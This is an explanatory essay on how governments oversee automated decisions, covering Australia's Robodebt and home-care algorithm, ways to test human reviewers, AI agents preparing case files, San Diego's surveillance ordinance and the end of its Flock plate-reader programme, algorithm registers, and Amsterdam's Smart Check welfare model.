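Ministers approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. They could not see the problem from the proposal, which was one of 51 in the social services portfolio's budget submission and did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle. But Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had earlier received a briefing that raised the need for new legislation. A royal commission criticised him in 2023, but the anti-corruption commission cleared him of corrupt conduct because he had reasonably relied on his department.

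Some officials had doubts about robodebt. According to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023), assistant director Tenille Collins worried in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with lawyers or outside groups. A director shared her reservations but felt he had no time to pursue them. Other staff told the royal commission that they felt silenced when they raised concerns.

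In 2017, Terry Carney and other tribunal members ruled against debts based on averaging. Human Services neither appealed those rulings nor changed its method, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Individual claimants could therefore win their cases while the system kept sending notices to everyone else. In 114 other cases, the tribunal accepted averaging without examining whether the law allowed it. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission she had not read the key ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

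The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also looked into the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The commission's findings about her and Withnell are not criminal convictions, and it cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the government's top legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, said parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

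Both scandals expose a weakness in Green's second stage. Elected politicians approved Robodebt and the Dutch benefit laws, so a vote protects people only if those voting get accurate information and care what it shows. The anti-corruption commission thought the most effective safeguard would have been an independent written legal opinion attached to the proposal.

In both cases, the nearest human was the claimant, who was accused and had to prove the accusation wrong. This differs from the usual moral crumple zone, in which a junior employee takes the blame.

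### Checking the reviewers and the system

An organisation can test reviewers by slipping cases with known errors into their work. Airports do this with baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a benefits office, the planted error might be an income record that belongs to someone else. The test directly measures the share of errors that reviewers correct, but a precise measurement requires many cases. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the measured rate is 40 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 27 to 54 percent. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones, and they work poorly for judgement calls with no agreed right answer. The organisation must also remove the planted cases before they affect anyone.

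In a random second review, a second person decides a sample of real cases afresh, without seeing the first decision or the machine's output, since either could sway them. This can uncover mistakes that nobody thought to plant. But a disagreement does not show who was right, and two officials trained in the same bad rule will agree. Serious errors may also be too rare to compare individual reviewers. If an office makes 10,000 decisions a year and 2 percent are wrong, a 5 percent sample will contain only about ten wrong decisions.

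Sending reviewers only the cases a system is uncertain about gives them more time for each one. This works only if the system's uncertainty matches its errors, and a model can be confident but wrong when it lacks a relevant fact. Robodebt's income averages, for example, looked exact but could be wrong. An office that routes cases this way should also review a random sample of the confident ones to find errors the system didn't flag.

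Many organisations track how often reviewers override the system, because the number is easy to collect. It says very little by itself. Imagine four offices that each decide 1,000 cases:

| Office | Override rate | Wrong outputs before review | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
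| C | 1% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1% | 200 | 2 | 8 | 206 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but A's reviewers remove most of the errors while B's do no better than choosing cases at random. Offices C and D both have low rates, C because its system is excellent and its reviewers are perfect, and D because hardly anyone challenges its poor system. A manager who demanded more overrides might improve D's decisions but would make C's worse.

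Green criticises official guidance that treats frequent agreement between reviewers and a system as a sign of automation. He argues that if a system needs constant overrides, the agency should fix it or stop using it. Override rates are still useful for deciding where to look, though someone then has to examine the cases. A sudden drop might mean that the workload has become too heavy, and Green suggests checking whether reviewers override more often for one racial group than another.

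Independent auditors can examine the method used to make decisions, which a reviewer who sees only one file usually can't. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies publish their algorithms and business rules so outside experts could test them. An auditor who relies on the agency for information can be misled, as the Ombudsman was, so the commission also recommended legally requiring officials to help the Ombudsman and strengthening the Ombudsman's powers to obtain information.

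Australia has carried out these reforms unevenly. The government accepted the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but promised only to consider the legal framework and audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. By February 2026 it had made the changes to budget proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman. Two months later, nothing had changed on the framework or the audit body, according to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026). Carney, the former tribunal member, reviews the wider reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* and thinks they protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes.

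Somebody also needs the authority to suspend a system. Human Services paused Robodebt in January 2017 to fix problems with the rollout, then restarted it after the Ombudsman's report. The department had a strong reason to continue, since the original plan forecast savings of about A$1 billion. It would be safer to give the power to someone whose budget does not depend on the system, and to agree in advance what will trigger a suspension, such as a tribunal ruling that the method is unlawful. But if the system pays benefits, suspending it without staff ready to take over could leave people with no money.

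### When an appeal goes back to the algorithm

Appeals can correct errors that reviewers missed, as long as someone makes a fresh decision. Australia's home care system shows what happens when no one does. Since November 2025, an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government-funded care an older person receives. It follows fixed rules and is not a trained model. An assessor talks to the person and enters details of their health, mobility and circumstances, and the algorithm assigns a funding level.

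The assessor cannot change that level, even if it seems clinically wrong. Early guidance had promised an override, but the government removed it before the launch. A human official still formally makes the decision, but according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the official must follow the method set out in the rules. At a Senate hearing covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was.

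An appeal could correct a badly recorded fact but not a bad rule. According to the 2026 New Daily article, a reviewer in the department or at the tribunal could only order another assessment, after which the system would decide again. HelloCare (2026) reported that people had made 989 requests for review by June 2026, though that number does not show how many of the results were wrong.

In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. A Senate committee wants to go further and change the law to let assessors override the algorithm, as Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*.

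Letting every assessor override the tool would bring back some of the inconsistency it was supposed to remove. Saving human judgement for appeals would limit this but help only those who appeal, and many people who need home care are too ill or confused to do so. The results of appeals also need to inform how the system works. The royal commission recommended that agencies bring significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal publish them.

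### When AI prepares the file

In the home-care system, a person gathers the facts and software decides. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, could do both. It might find a claimant's records, summarise them, recommend a refusal, stop the payment and send the letter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates a recommendation, a decision and its execution, so that permission for one does not imply permission for the next. It also proposes an auditable record of the whole chain, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another.

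Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent performs ten steps and gets each one right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 18 percent of cases will contain at least one mistake. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may not notice, because even if the agent opened the wrong person's record at the start, everything after that could be consistent. Approving every step would take too long, so it makes sense to require a person's approval before the actions that are hardest to undo, such as stopping a payment or issuing a debt notice. A full record of the agent's steps helps investigators afterwards, but it can prevent harm only if someone reads it in time.

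A different problem arises if AI drafts the record that the reviewer reads. The Allegheny screeners, who caught many misleading scores, could open the original files. A reviewer who has only an AI-written summary gets the evidence and the recommendation from the same source. If the summary leaves out a claimant's remark that a job ended in June, nothing on the page will look wrong. Unlike Australia's home-care assessors, this reviewer can change the result, but has not met the person and so might not know that anything is missing.

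The office could keep the original documents and recordings and make them easy to open. Second reviewers could start from these instead of the summary, and the planted errors could include summaries with an important fact removed. Public services have little evidence so far on how many such omissions their staff would catch, so an office that adopts AI-written case notes would need to run these tests itself.

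## Have local laws on police surveillance technology given communities control?

Surveillance oversight ordinances give residents the power, through their elected council, to refuse police technology. Planted errors and second reviews can make an office better at using a system, but they don't give residents that power. In December 2025, San Diego's council voted under one of these ordinances to let the police keep using licence plate readers. Eleven months later, it used the same ordinance to end the programme.

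### How a surveillance tool gets approved

San Diego passed its Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance in 2022. It covers devices and software that gather or analyse information about identifiable people, including face recognition and social media monitoring. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) outlines the process, and the details are in the City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), which amended the law:

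1. The police write a use policy that states what the tool is for, who may use it, how long they will keep the data and who else may see it.
2. They present the policy at public meetings for every council district where they plan to use the tool. Usually they hold one central meeting and broadcast it to other sites.
3. They write an impact report on the tool's costs, risks, alternatives and record elsewhere.
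4. The Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, can support the proposal, ask for changes, object or take no position. If it does nothing for 90 days, the police can go to the council without its advice.
5. The council votes. It may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the use will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.
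6. Every year the police report on how they used the tool, whom they shared data with, what complaints they received and any violations of the policy. The council can then keep, change or withdraw its approval.

Staff can use an unapproved tool in an emergency that threatens death, serious injury or significant property damage, but they must report the use and stop when the emergency ends.

People can also sue if the city uses surveillance technology on them in a way that materially violates the ordinance or a use policy. They can recover their losses, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 per day, whichever is greater. But they must first send the city a written claim, and the city has a defence in court if it fixes the violation within 30 days. A winning plaintiff can recover at most $15,000 in lawyers' fees. That would cover little of the cost of a contested case about a police database, so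 few lawyers are likely to take one on.

### Fourteen places in 2020

In *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (2020), law professor Mailyn Fidler examined the early results of these laws. Fidler argues that they fill a gap left by the courts, which can review surveillance only after it has happened. Federal courts took more than ten years to rule consistently that police need a warrant to use Stingrays, devices that can monitor phones' locations and communications, and by then many police forces had them.

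Fidler found active oversight in seven of the 14 places and none in four others: Somerville, Lawrence, Yellow Springs and Palo Alto. Madison and New York had adopted their laws too recently to judge, and public documents did not show what Nashville had done. The inactive places tended to be small, and Fidler suggests that their police may have had no new tools to submit. Of the seven active places, only Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had approved tools or policies, required changes to policies and completed annual reports.

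The laws were weakest on the companies that sell the technology. Vendors often require police to sign secrecy agreements, which can keep a tool's use from coming up in court. Only Oakland, Lawrence and Yellow Springs banned these agreements, and of the three only Oakland had active oversight. San Diego's later ordinance voids secrecy clauses that conflict with it and requires the city to publish its surveillance contracts as far as the law allows.

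Fidler considered the laws promising and recommended that more cities adopt them. But a city could count as active if its officials filed reports and its council approved everything, so the study does not show how much control residents gained. San Diego's first review of existing police technology suggests that refusals can be rare. The council approved all 54 use policies in one evening in December 2025, 52 of them unanimously (KPBS, 2025). The session lasted nearly six hours, an average of less than seven minutes per policy, and two policies attracted most of the controversy.

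One evening in one city is too little evidence to establish a national refusal rate. A low rate would also be hard to interpret, because police may drop or narrow proposals they expect to be refused.

Vincent Southerland, a law professor at New York University, raised a more basic objection in *The Master's Tools and a Mission* (2023), a UCLA Law Review article: a procedure for approving surveillance can legitimise it. Once a tool has been through hearings and a vote, it appears to be the community's choice, even if it was opposed by the people police watch most. San Diego's 54 approvals illustrate the concern, because each gave a tool that police were already using an official finding that its benefits outweighed its costs. But Southerland also argued that opponents could use these laws to resist police surveillance and eventually abolish it.

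Supporters make a similar case. Lilly Irani, a professor at the University of California San Diego who campaigned for the ordinance, called it "a tool for organizing and practicing democracy over technology" in Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech Away From Police*. Irani argued that the ordinance would at least let residents find out about a new technology and press their representatives to reject it. Without such a law, police can start using a technology before most people know it exists, as San Diego's police did with the city's streetlights.

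### Streetlights with cameras in them

*The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), covers the history. PANA works with immigrants and refugees and helped lead the campaign against the cameras.

In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. Its sustainability department had proposed them to inform residents about traffic and parking. The police took well over a year to realise that the 3,000 lights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to investigate crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy killing a man who was running away, and prosecutors used the footage to convict the deputy.

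The police were using the lights for a purpose other than the one the city had approved. More than 30 organisations formed the TRUST SD coalition to oppose this. In September 2020 Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the cameras turned off until the city had a surveillance ordinance.

The council passed the ordinance unanimously in August 2022, but according to Gizmodo, the police had already won two amendments that the coalition opposed. One exempted city employees who work with federal agencies such as the FBI, and the other capped lawyers' fees. The police also wanted to exempt any tool they used under a warrant, but city leaders showed little interest.

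### Delays and exemptions

The ordinance originally gave departments one year to get their existing technology approved. By mid-2023 they had identified more than 300 technologies that needed review, StateScoop reported. None had completed the process, according to Cities Today. That August the council extended the deadline to September 2026.

Mayor Todd Gloria, Faulconer's successor, argued in Inside San Diego's *From the Mayor's Desk* that the law was too broad because it covered tools such as the 911 dispatch system and Google Maps. Each review took about six months and required nine community meetings, one per council district. Separate meetings for each of 300 technologies would have meant 2,700 meetings. A council that has to approve hundreds of routine tools may also have little time for the few that worry people.

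In February 2024 the council narrowed the law on the mayor's recommendation. The amended text exempts databases run by other government agencies, fixed security cameras that protect city property, technology that the city uses to investigate its own employees, and software that police use to analyse data from approved tools. Some of these exemptions make the law more workable, since few residents would want the city to hold nine meetings about a camera in a city car park. The exemption for analytical software is harder to defend, because software can reveal much more from data already collected.

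Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed how the police had interpreted that exemption. In December 2025 they signed a contract for a free one-year trial of Flock Nova, from Flock Safety, which makes the city's plate readers. Nova lets officers search plate readings, video, emergency calls, police records and data from other forces together. The police said they did not need approval because Nova analysed data from tools that were already approved. That argument is weaker for the outside data Nova can access, although other exemptions cover some outside databases.

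The police also said that they would not have put plate data into Nova, had never activated it and no longer planned to. The Privacy Advisory Board did not know of the contract until Axios obtained it through a records request and shared it with them. The board's chair, Tim Blood, said that exempt tools never reach the board and that it has no say over what is exempt. City departments assess for themselves whether the law covers a tool, so a department that wants a tool can keep it out of review.

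### From approval to removal

A licence plate reader photographs passing vehicles and stores each plate, with the time and place, in a searchable database. In 2024, San Diego began using readers attached to 500 new streetlight cameras. The city had contracted with Ubicquia for the cameras without competitive bidding, and Ubicquia brought in Flock Safety to run the readers. OB Rag's *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network* (2025), which reposts part of a Union-Tribune article, reports that the police deleted readings after 30 days unless they needed them for an active investigation. The police captain who handled the contract later retired and went to work for Flock, a move one council member called "totally inappropriate".

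In November 2025, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) advised the council to stop using the licence plate readers until the police had fixed several problems. The board concluded that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the ordinance. Nobody at the city appeared to be checking Flock's security audits, and the one Flock supplied did not cover privacy. The ordinance also requires the police to summarise and answer residents' complaints in their annual report, and they had not properly done either.

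The board also wanted Flock to confirm in writing that no third party had accessed the data, apart from the access the police had already reported. It said there was no practical way to check this independently, because the data was stored on Amazon's servers and the available logs probably covered only the police department's own part of the system. Written confirmation would make it easier to hold Flock to account if the statement proved false, but the city would still have to trust the company.

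The council did not follow the board's advice. On 9 December it voted 5–3 to keep the readers and 6–2 to keep the streetlight cameras. Hundreds of people spoke, most of them against the readers. The next day, two council leaders asked the police to look for other vendors. In their memo, *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia* (LaCava and Lee, 2025), they cited a "significant shift at the federal level" that had made residents more worried about the safety of surveillance data.

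Opponents tried again through the budget. In June 2026 four of the nine council members backed cutting the $2 million contract, one short of a majority, according to Voice of San Diego. The proposal would have restored money for libraries, so the choice looked like one between children's services and cameras. Raul Campillo, a council member who supported the readers, called this "a false comparison", KPBS reported in *Some library hours restored in San Diego budget* (2026). He said the cameras had caught people who had beaten families to death in his district.

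The council majority turned against the licence plate readers in October, when Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for them, changed his mind (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). He said that families feared federal immigration officers were using the readers. About a week later, a council committee voted to end the programme, but the full council had yet to vote, and Mayor Gloria, who still supported the readers, could veto its decision.

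*San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026) reported on 12 November that police had used the plate readers in an internal investigation. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026) summarizes press reports on the case. In 2025 an officer came under suspicion of having a sexual relationship with a woman he had met while answering a domestic violence call. Investigators had the plate data searched for his car and hers. The search did not show the two cars near each other, but his patrol car's location data later placed it at her home. The department said its policy allowed such searches and that it had used the readers in six misconduct investigations. Critics thought the searches clearly broke the city's use policy.

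Campillo withdrew his support the same day. Gloria said the next day that he would not veto a decision to end the programme, because Flock and the city's use of it had "clearly lost public trust". On 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw its approval of the readers. It also ended the streetlight cameras in a separate vote.

By noon the next day, every police officer had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down. The police could keep data they had already saved as evidence, and the city was working with Flock to delete the rest. Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras for free. PANA reports that San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut down a fixed network of plate readers.

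### What the ordinance did, and what politics did

An elected government can end a surveillance programme without a special law, and many have done so. San Diego shut down its first camera network two years before the ordinance existed, because residents organised and the mayor ordered it. The 2026 attempt to cut the contract went through the ordinary budget. The ACLU counted 25 jurisdictions with such laws in early 2025, while a campaign group counted more than 200 that had dropped Flock by August 2026. Unless the number of ordinances has grown several times over, most of the places that dropped Flock had none.

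San Diego's ordinance helped in three ways. It put the readers on the council's agenda every year, so their supporters had to keep defending them. The council president, Joe LaCava, was able to bring the 2026 review forward from December when the internal affairs story broke, and the council voted four days later. The ordinance also led to the board's detailed criticisms, which opponents could cite instead of relying on general unease about cameras. Finally, it let the council withdraw approval for the technology as well as end a contract, so the police would need another vote before using a different company's readers.

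The ordinance's test for approval was the same in December 2025 and November 2026. Whitburn changed his mind because of federal immigration enforcement, and Campillo because of a news story. Whitburn's switch had already given opponents a majority of five. Campillo's gave them six, enough to override a veto, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of a KPBS report. The scandal's main effect was therefore to remove the mayor's power to save the programme by veto, though it may also have persuaded him not to try.

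The reporting rules worked less well than the annual vote. The ordinance requires police to disclose internal investigations related to surveillance technology and any violations of the use policy. But a journalist brought the internal affairs searches to wide attention, and another revealed the Nova contract. The department considered neither a breach, and a report that relies on police to identify their own violations will tend to omit disputed ones. Independent audits could help, but the board noted that San Diego had no paid professional privacy staff.

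### The case for the cameras

Police departments say that plate readers help them find suspects and stolen cars, and San Diego's department says it is short of officers. According to *San Diego Council Keeps License-Plate Reader Network Under Tighter Rules*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, police credited the network with helping in about 600 investigations and four solved homicides, leading to more than 400 arrests, and recovering almost $6 million in stolen property. Aarons (2026), in *San Diego Police Chief Wahl defends license plate camera readers*, reported that the police chief, Scott Wahl, also defended the system's safeguards in an interview a week before the final vote.

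These benefits are probably real in some cases. A detective who has only a partial description of a car can use the database to find where it went, which might otherwise take days of asking shops for video. But the totals do not measure how many of the crimes police would have solved anyway. The readers led to 50 additional arrests if police would have made 350 of the 400 without them, or 300 if police would have made only 100.

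The Privacy Advisory Board made a similar point about homicides. The police's annual report credited the readers with assisting in 11 homicide cases, and the board asked how many homicides there had been in total and at what rates police had closed cases before they had the readers. It recognised that a full comparison of costs and benefits would be difficult, partly because historical data were lacking. But the ordinance required the council to decide whether the benefits outweighed the costs, so the council made that finding in 2025 without good evidence of the benefits.

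The harms are no easier to measure. Nobody knows how many people avoided a clinic, a school or a protest because of the cameras, or how many feared the cameras but didn't change their behavior. Some misuse becomes public. Kirkwood (2026) reported in *San Jose officer fired for using Flock cameras* that the city fired an officer for allegedly using Flock data to help a relative find a domestic violence victim. But we can learn little from these cases about how common misuse is.

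Researchers could use the shutdown to measure the benefits better. They could compare how the share of car thefts and robberies that San Diego police solve changes after November 2026 with the trend in similar cities that kept their readers. Other changes in policing could affect the result, but this comparison would be more informative than a list of cases in which officers consulted the database.

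### Other cities leave, and many more join

San Diego's decision was part of a wider movement. According to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), the campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that dropped Flock between 2021 and late August 2026. Of these, 165 did so in 2026, including 90 in August, about four times as many as in July. Their reasons included cost, misuse by officers and data sharing between agencies.

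Flock replied that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026, but it did not say how many new customers it had. If its count of departures matched Secure Justice's, that ratio would mean about 1,650 new customers. The two counts may not be comparable, however, because Secure Justice includes counties and contracts that ended early, while Flock refers to cities and non-renewals. Flock also said that more than 5,000 communities used its products, so 214 departures would equal only about 4 percent of its current total. Departures were accelerating sharply, but as of August the network showed little sign of shrinking.

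Some councils that worried about Flock remained open to plate readers. In January 2026 Santa Cruz voted 6–1 to end its contract but left open the possibility of a replacement, according to Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock* (2026). KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026) reports that San Jose kept its cameras in March but scaled back parts of the programme.

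Ending a contract does not always switch off the cameras. In San Diego, Flock disconnected its services within four days of the vote. But Charles (2026) reports in *City Votes to Cancel Flock Surveillance Cameras. The Company Just Ignores Them* that Flock's cameras in Plymouth and Dayton, Minnesota, stayed active after the cities cancelled their contracts, amid disputes over removal. According to the headline, the company ignored the cities, but such disputes can also arise from contracts that are unclear about when service ends and who removes the equipment. A city can reduce the risk by settling both points, and a deadline for deleting the data, before it signs.

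### Shared data and one city's choice

Flock's customers can search license plate data from other communities in its network. Much of the product's value to police comes from this sharing, because a stolen car can be driven to another city. A council that approves cameras for its own police may therefore also be giving other agencies a way to track its residents.

Councils do not always know how much access to their data they have given. In Mountain View, California, the police chief disclosed in early 2026 that unauthorised agencies had searched the city's data for more than a year, San José Spotlight reported. The city turned its cameras off on 2 February and cancelled the contract three weeks later. In Santa Cruz, outside agencies had reportedly accessed plate data on behalf of federal law enforcement, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

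San Diego's police said they did not share license plate data with other agencies, but The Dispute Index reports that outside agencies, including ICE and the Border Patrol, ran nearly 13,000 searches of the city's data before the department discovered the access and closed it. The council could set strict rules for its own police, but those rules could not protect residents from searches the city had not noticed.

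San Diego has left the network, and its own cameras no longer record its residents, but license plate readers in other cities can still record them when they drive there, and other agencies may be able to search those records. Each city that leaves makes the shared database a little less useful, as Secure Justice's director, Brian Hofer, points out. But a single city cannot protect its residents from being tracked across a whole region, which is one reason to set some rules at a higher level of government.

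### Federal and private routes around a council

Local police can also get access to surveillance technology through federal programmes, and Fidler notes that the decision to take part often bypasses elected local officials. Ten of the 14 laws in her study addressed this. San Diego's requires council approval before the city accepts federal money or donated equipment for surveillance. But it exempts the work of city staff assigned to federal task forces, and it defines a task force broadly enough to include collaborations with state employees. An officer on a task force could therefore use a tool that the council had never considered, or had rejected for the city's own police.

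Private cameras also give police a way around local surveillance laws. Flock sells to private customers as well as governments, so a shopping centre or residents' association could install number-plate readers on its own land without asking the council. San Diego's ordinance requires a review before city staff work with an outside organisation to introduce new surveillance technology, but it does not prevent anyone from giving police evidence from a surveillance tool for a criminal investigation, or police from accepting it.

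That rule makes sense for a shopkeeper who has filmed a robbery and should be able to give police the video. It is harder to justify if a private network supplies police with plate data every day, since the result may be much like the programme the council ended. San Francisco's ordinance requires a department to get approval before it agrees to receive data regularly from someone else's surveillance technology.

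## How have cities governed the algorithms they use themselves?

Surveillance ordinances target cameras and similar tools. Cities also use software to check benefit claims, enforce parking rules and sort residents' complaints, and a department can often introduce it without a vote. Some cities publish a register of their algorithms or write internal policies for staff. Others set conditions when they buy software, or ask a board of experts or residents for advice.

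### What the registers list

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first public algorithm registers in September 2020. Wray (2020) reported in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* that Helsinki's early entries included chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about parking. Amsterdam listed a system for monitoring parking and another for categorising problems residents reported.

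Cath and Jansen's *Dutch Comfort* (2021) pointed out that Amsterdam's register had three entries and covered only systems housed by the municipality, so residents could not learn from it about algorithms used by the police or the courts. The city had chosen uses that few people objected to, and a reader could easily assume the register was complete.

Registers have since spread. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites counts of 34 in the EU and 69 repositories worldwide by 2024. Most governments are still not required to publish one. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18 percent of countries require disclosure of government AI systems.

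The Netherlands has a national register as well as local ones, and registration is voluntary. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, complained in *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025) that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5 percent of the roughly 1,000 entries had a fundamental rights assessment. The register had grown to 1,421 descriptions by April 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

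Nobody knows what share of the total that is. In 2023, members of parliament asked how many high-risk algorithms central government used. The government answered, in Officiële Bekendmakingen, that it had no overview and hoped the register would provide one. A municipality with no entries in the register may be hiding its systems, may have lost track of them, or may not have any.

A test by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, suggests that cities often lose track of the algorithms they use. The group sent freedom of information requests to the ten largest Dutch municipalities for existing documents about their algorithms. Only Nijmegen answered within the legal limit of four weeks, according to the group's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025). Four cities provided documents, which showed that the most invasive systems were often aimed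 at welfare recipients, teenagers and people in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

A register limited to AI as the EU defines it could leave out simple programs that award or recover benefits, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns. Such a register might have omitted Robodebt, which used nothing more complex than dividing an annual income by 26.

### Inside one entry

A system can be on the register and still be hard to judge. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied one entry with eight people from a Dutch municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups. The entry describes Avola, which caseworkers use when assessing whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies written rules instead of using a trained model, and legal experts have checked those rules against the legislation.

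The entry lists the data that Avola uses and the laws it applies. It states that the caseworker has the final say, but does not describe the conditions in which caseworkers exercise it. For the data protection and fundamental rights assessments, the entry gives only the word "Yes", without stating who carried them out, what they found, or whether they cover the version now in use.

Municipal staff gave the researchers the rights assessment. In the field for the error measures the city used, someone had written that errors were so marginal that "no number can be attached" to them, so a resident who obtained the document would still not find an error rate. The entry mentions a complaints procedure, but one civil society participant could not tell from it how the city would handle a complaint in practice. A complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case, and if nobody compares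 complaints across cases, the same faulty rule could produce dozens of them without anyone noticing a pattern.

This small study covers a single entry, but the problem it describes is built into registers generally, because the body that uses a system usually writes its entry, and Peljto and colleagues note that nobody has to verify the entry independently.

### Do residents use them?

The available evidence suggests that few people use public algorithm registers. The Dutch national register had about 400 visitors a week in 2023, not counting visitors to Amsterdam's own register. In May 2023, Amsterdam asked 200 members of an existing survey panel about the city's algorithms, and 99 responded. According to openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*, 94 percent of respondents had never heard of the register. Awareness across the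 city was probably no higher, since people who complete a survey on this subject are likely to be more interested in it than other residents.

One respondent pointed out that to challenge a decision, you first need to know that an algorithm was involved. A register is organised by system, but a resident who has been refused a benefit starts with the refusal letter. Naming the system in that letter would probably send more people to the register than any publicity campaign.

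Professional watchdogs are a more plausible audience, but those interviewed for *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) did not currently find the registers useful either. The paper draws on interviews with 27 people at Dutch public bodies, oversight authorities and campaign groups. Nieuwenhuizen nevertheless calls registration "a meaningful box-ticking exercise", because filling in the form may push officials to ask whether a system is justified and who is responsible for it. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't depend on residents reading the entry.

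### Amsterdam tries to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam did much more with one system than a register requires. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers were using their own judgement to choose them, and more than half of the investigations they started found no wrongdoing. An investigation is unpleasant even for applicants who are cleared, because officials can demand their bank statements, summon them or visit their homes unannounced, and the payment may be delayed.

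The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by journalists from three outlets, reports that the city hoped to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million annually. (The city's document may not have meant "a year" for the 125.)

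The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and sent those above 0.56 for investigation. It used a type of algorithm whose predictions people can trace to individual characteristics. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also tried to leave out details such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity.

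Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. If investigators had been harder on some groups, the model could learn the same bias. The past cases also didn't reflect ordinary practice. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of them were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of people.

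### The recipients' council says no

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop Smart Check.

Its members thought that treating characteristics such as age as signs of risk was discriminatory. They also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. That figure slightly understates the model's possible use, since Smart Check looked for serious errors of any kind and most errors are not fraud. But the objection did not depend on the model's accuracy, because even a perfectly accurate model would have profiled every applicant to find a small minority.

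The city followed part of the advice by removing age and reducing the number of variables, then continued with the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it.

### Four ways to be fair

In May 2022 the team ran the model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results by nationality:

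| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

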